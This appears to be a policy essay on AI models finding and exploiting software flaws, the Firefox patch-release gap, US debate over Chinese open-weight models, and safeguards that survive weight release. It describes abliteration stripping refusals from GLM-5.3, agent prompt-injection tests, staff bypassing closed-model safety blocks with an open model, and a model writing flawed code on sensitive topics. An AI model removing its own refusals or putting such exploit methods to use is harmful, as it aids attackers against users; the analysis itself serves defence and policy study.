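The best evidence for the approach comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148, then used an early copy of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 in version 150. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why such searches might favour defenders permanently. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert labour looking for it. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw that an expert could, that labour no longer gives the attacker an advantage. Mozilla's engineers had found no kind of flaw that humans could discover but the model could not, and they concluded that defenders could win decisively.

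That conclusion assumes that the defender has the model, looks everywhere and finishes before attackers catch up. Firefox has a full-time security team and an invitation from Anthropic, but many small projects have neither. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, says Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good, but notes that the companies behind them turned them into paid products after the initial funding. Meanwhile, anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, day and night.

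Z.ai tried a brief version of the same idea. It let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks it held back the weights, according to Axios. Two weeks is a short time to fix software and release the fix. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that a median of 19 days passed between Mozilla fixing a flaw in Firefox's code and releasing a version with the fix. If a partner had found a flaw on the first day and Mozilla had fixed it on the second, the flaw would typically still have been in users' browsers when the weights came out.

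### What happened to Firefox

Epoch AI's report of 29 October 2026 is about that interval between fix and release. Firefox is open-source, so its developers write a fix into public code before users receive it in a new version. In between, an attacker can read the fix and see what was wrong while nearly everyone's browser still has the flaw. Security engineers call a flaw with a public fix an N-day and one with no fix a zero-day.

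GLM-5.3 built six attacks from such fixes, each in 12 to 48 hours and for roughly $1,000. Together they covered every Firefox release between 17 September and 26 October. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that visiting a web page was enough for an attack to read files on a person's computer. To escape the sandbox in which Firefox isolates web pages, the attacks also needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. The model rediscovered it every time. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

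The second flaw gives some reason to doubt Mozilla's optimism. By then its engineers had been using Mythos Preview for about half a year, so either their search had missed the flaw or someone had introduced it since. A model that anyone can download found it repeatedly. But Mozilla's repair blocked all six attacks at once, so a new attacker would have to find another way out of the sandbox.

Epoch AI also tried to exploit Google's Chrome and failed after spending about $100,000. Heavily defended software can evidently still withstand the open-weight models of autumn 2026, though a stronger model might succeed. Chrome's defences help only people who keep it up to date. Anthropic's testers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws in the browser, and it combined them into an exploit at a cost of $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention, Kumari reports.

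Someone who installs an update *i* days after its release, when the fix had been public for *s* days before that, is open to attack for

*s* + *i* − *b*

days, where *b* is how long an attacker needs to build the exploit. If the result is negative, the update arrived in time. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which Anthropic cites, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. With Firefox's 19 days for *s*, the change looks like this:

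| Who | Attacker needs 30 days | Attacker needs 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| A person who updates on the day of release | protected | 17 days exposed |
| An organisation that takes another 30 days | 19 days exposed | 47 days exposed |

The 30 days in the bottom row are an assumption, but organisations commonly take weeks or months to install a fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams have to test an update in case it crashes something, and that many fixes require taking systems offline. The WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix that would have stopped it. Attackers have also become faster outside laboratories. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that someone exploited a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, in a real attack less than ten hours after the flaw was disclosed. It is not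 known whether the attacker had help from AI.

A six-month lag is more than nine times as long as Firefox's 19-day interval, so it gives a well-staffed vendor plenty of time to find and repair the flaws its product already has. It helps much less with flaws found later. Once attackers can download a model as good as GLM-5.3, every new fix gives them a new opportunity, however far ahead the closed models are. The most valuable use of the lag may be to shorten intervals like Firefox's, as Epoch AI urged developers to do. Epoch AI also advised against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could chain those flaws together.

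Anthropic had warned about the same interval in June, after Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. GLM-5.3's weights were due less than three months later. That was perhaps long enough for a browser maker to change how it ships updates, but it was too short for a hospital with equipment it can't easily switch off.

### Limiting dangerous releases

In July 2026 the arrival of Kimi K3 set off an argument in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight models. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese ones by American companies, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

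He feared most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether weights are published, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. His lesser fear was that criminals would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models were probably riskier in this respect, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But criminals are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them.

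Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests matter most for open models, because developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The usual objection is regulatory capture. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear it, and Altman's licensing proposal met the same charge in 2023. Amodei's opposition to a ban that would have removed some of his competitors counts in his favour, but his other two measures would still hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Testing would burden smaller publishers less than the critics suggest if, as he wants, it exempted less capable models from start-ups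 and universities. He does not say in his post what should happen to a model that fails.

It also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. For example, Amazon Ergo trailed the best Chinese open-weight models, so an American law that stopped Amazon from publishing it would not have delayed the public's access to that level of general ability. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

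### Sanctions and bans on Chinese models

Two Republican House committee chairmen went further than Amodei. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes 12 recommendations, including prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring recipients from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them.

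The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think a model would be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

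They also argued that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after five months. Five months is hardly different from six, but a model half a year old could do more damage than before.

Their most concrete case came from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find and exploit flaws. The Korean attack is therefore important, but it is unclear whether the attacker could have succeeded without AI or with a closed model. A ban on Chinese models in American government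 offices would not have prevented it.

Such a ban has a different purpose, protecting the government from models that might behave badly. The need for that protection does not depend on the lag, but with a shorter lag, a ban makes agencies and contractors give up better models. The evidence of danger to users is mixed. The Manhattan Institute cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a security company, that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. It also acknowledges no public evidence of a state planting a hidden backdoor in a Chinese model.

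In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) called the chairmen's discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have problems that tests miss. He pointed out that the companies the chairmen investigated already took precautions. DoorDash, for instance, treated all its models' output as untrusted.

So far the administration has preferred milder steps. It has considered requiring companies such as Airbnb to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July, but officials have not punished any Chinese AI company for it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that companies were responding with technical defences instead. Anthropic, for example, had stopped users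 from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

Sanctions are meant to lengthen the lag, but they may not add many months. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, and still produced GLM-5.3. Wider limits on chips might do more. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Officials had accused Moonshot AI of using servers in Thailand. Members of both parties were also trying to attach stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

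The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may change which bills pass. Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when companies use AI to build new models. Because those changes concern what developers do internally, the government would learn more about the frontier, but the changes would not affect what foreign companies publish.

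### Publishing more American models

On 24 July, while the US government was deciding how to respond to Kimi K3, 32 companies and industry groups published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. Nvidia, Meta, IBM and OpenAI signed. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

The tech companies and organizations backing open-weight models admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises their reasons. They argued that competition among models would lower prices, and that customers would control their own data and avoid dependence on one provider. They also argued that attackers would use advanced AI in any case, so defenders needed models of comparable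 strength, and that relying only on closed models could create single points of failure.

The break-in at Hugging Face that same month supports the point about defenders. When the company's staff tried to use closed models to analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked their requests because they looked like hacking. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own servers. A vetted-access programme might have helped if Hugging Face had joined one beforehand, but with an open model the staff didn't need anyone's permission during the emergency.

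Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite might be true in biology, where a capable model could perhaps help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, the present lag would be too short for biology, and neither preparing faster nor publishing more would make up for that. The signatories' argument is stronger for hacking, because a defender can repair software in days.

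The economic case is the strongest part of the letter. The House investigation found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when bought through an API, though it did not calculate what companies pay to run open models themselves. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight model downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

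As Uren argued, publicity will achieve little without an alternative to buy, and he wanted the government to help create one. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October, and Amazon published Ergo days after his late-November article, so American companies now have domestic options. These models are somewhat weaker than the best Chinese ones, and whether they are cheap enough will depend largely on hosting firms' prices.

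According to the Manhattan Institute, developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around them. The institute proposes making antitrust protection conditional on releases that follow a predictable schedule. Each model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratory's intellectual property. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow.

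The reason is the marginal-risk test. A new open model adds little danger if it only matches what people can already download, but customers have little reason to switch unless it is at least as good. A scheduled release would therefore have to be about as capable as the best existing open model, and perhaps win customers through a better licence or safer code. In early December that meant matching Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company would be giving away the equivalent of a model about three months old, and might not think antitrust protection is enough in return.

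As the lag shrinks, the exchange therefore becomes safer for the public, and the laboratories lose more by it. With a two-year lag, they could have published old models and lost little, and anyone near the frontier would have ignored those models.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not keep it safe after its weights are published, because people who download it can weaken the refusals. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 with a technique called abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and suppresses it. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work. The House chairmen put the cost of stripping such safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

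A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals reveals nothing. Moonshot AI's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest recent example, and by the company's own figures it had limited effect. Excluding cybersecurity material from the training doubled the model's failure rate on the company's hacking test, but the model kept about nine-tenths of its score. K3.1 Pro also did far better on ExploitBench than its predecessor, so general improvement in programming and reasoning probably more than made up for whatever the filtering removed.

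Hacking is probably the hardest subject to filter, because most of it is ordinary programming applied with bad intentions. Knowledge of particular pathogens may be easier to separate from the rest of biology. Even then, a user could fine-tune the missing material back in or paste documents into a prompt. Amodei mentions another approach, modular training, which he described only as promising. The method, which Anthropic worked on with AE Studio, aims to confine a kind of knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer can leave out of the published files.

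Some protections survive the release of a model's weights because the person running the model wants them. An AI agent that reads web pages or emails may follow hidden instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly available attacks of this kind, and none succeeded. The model withstood more of the sustained attempts than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models. A year earlier, CAISI had found that agents running on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those running on leading American models. Resistance to these attacks protects ordinary businesses that run agents, so they have good reason to keep it, but it does not stop a criminal from using the same model.

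Safeguards in the weights do not need any particular lag, but they work against deliberate misuse only if every publisher of comparable models adopts them. An attacker can download either of two Chinese models whose developers made opposite choices within three months of each other. Moonshot AI removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.
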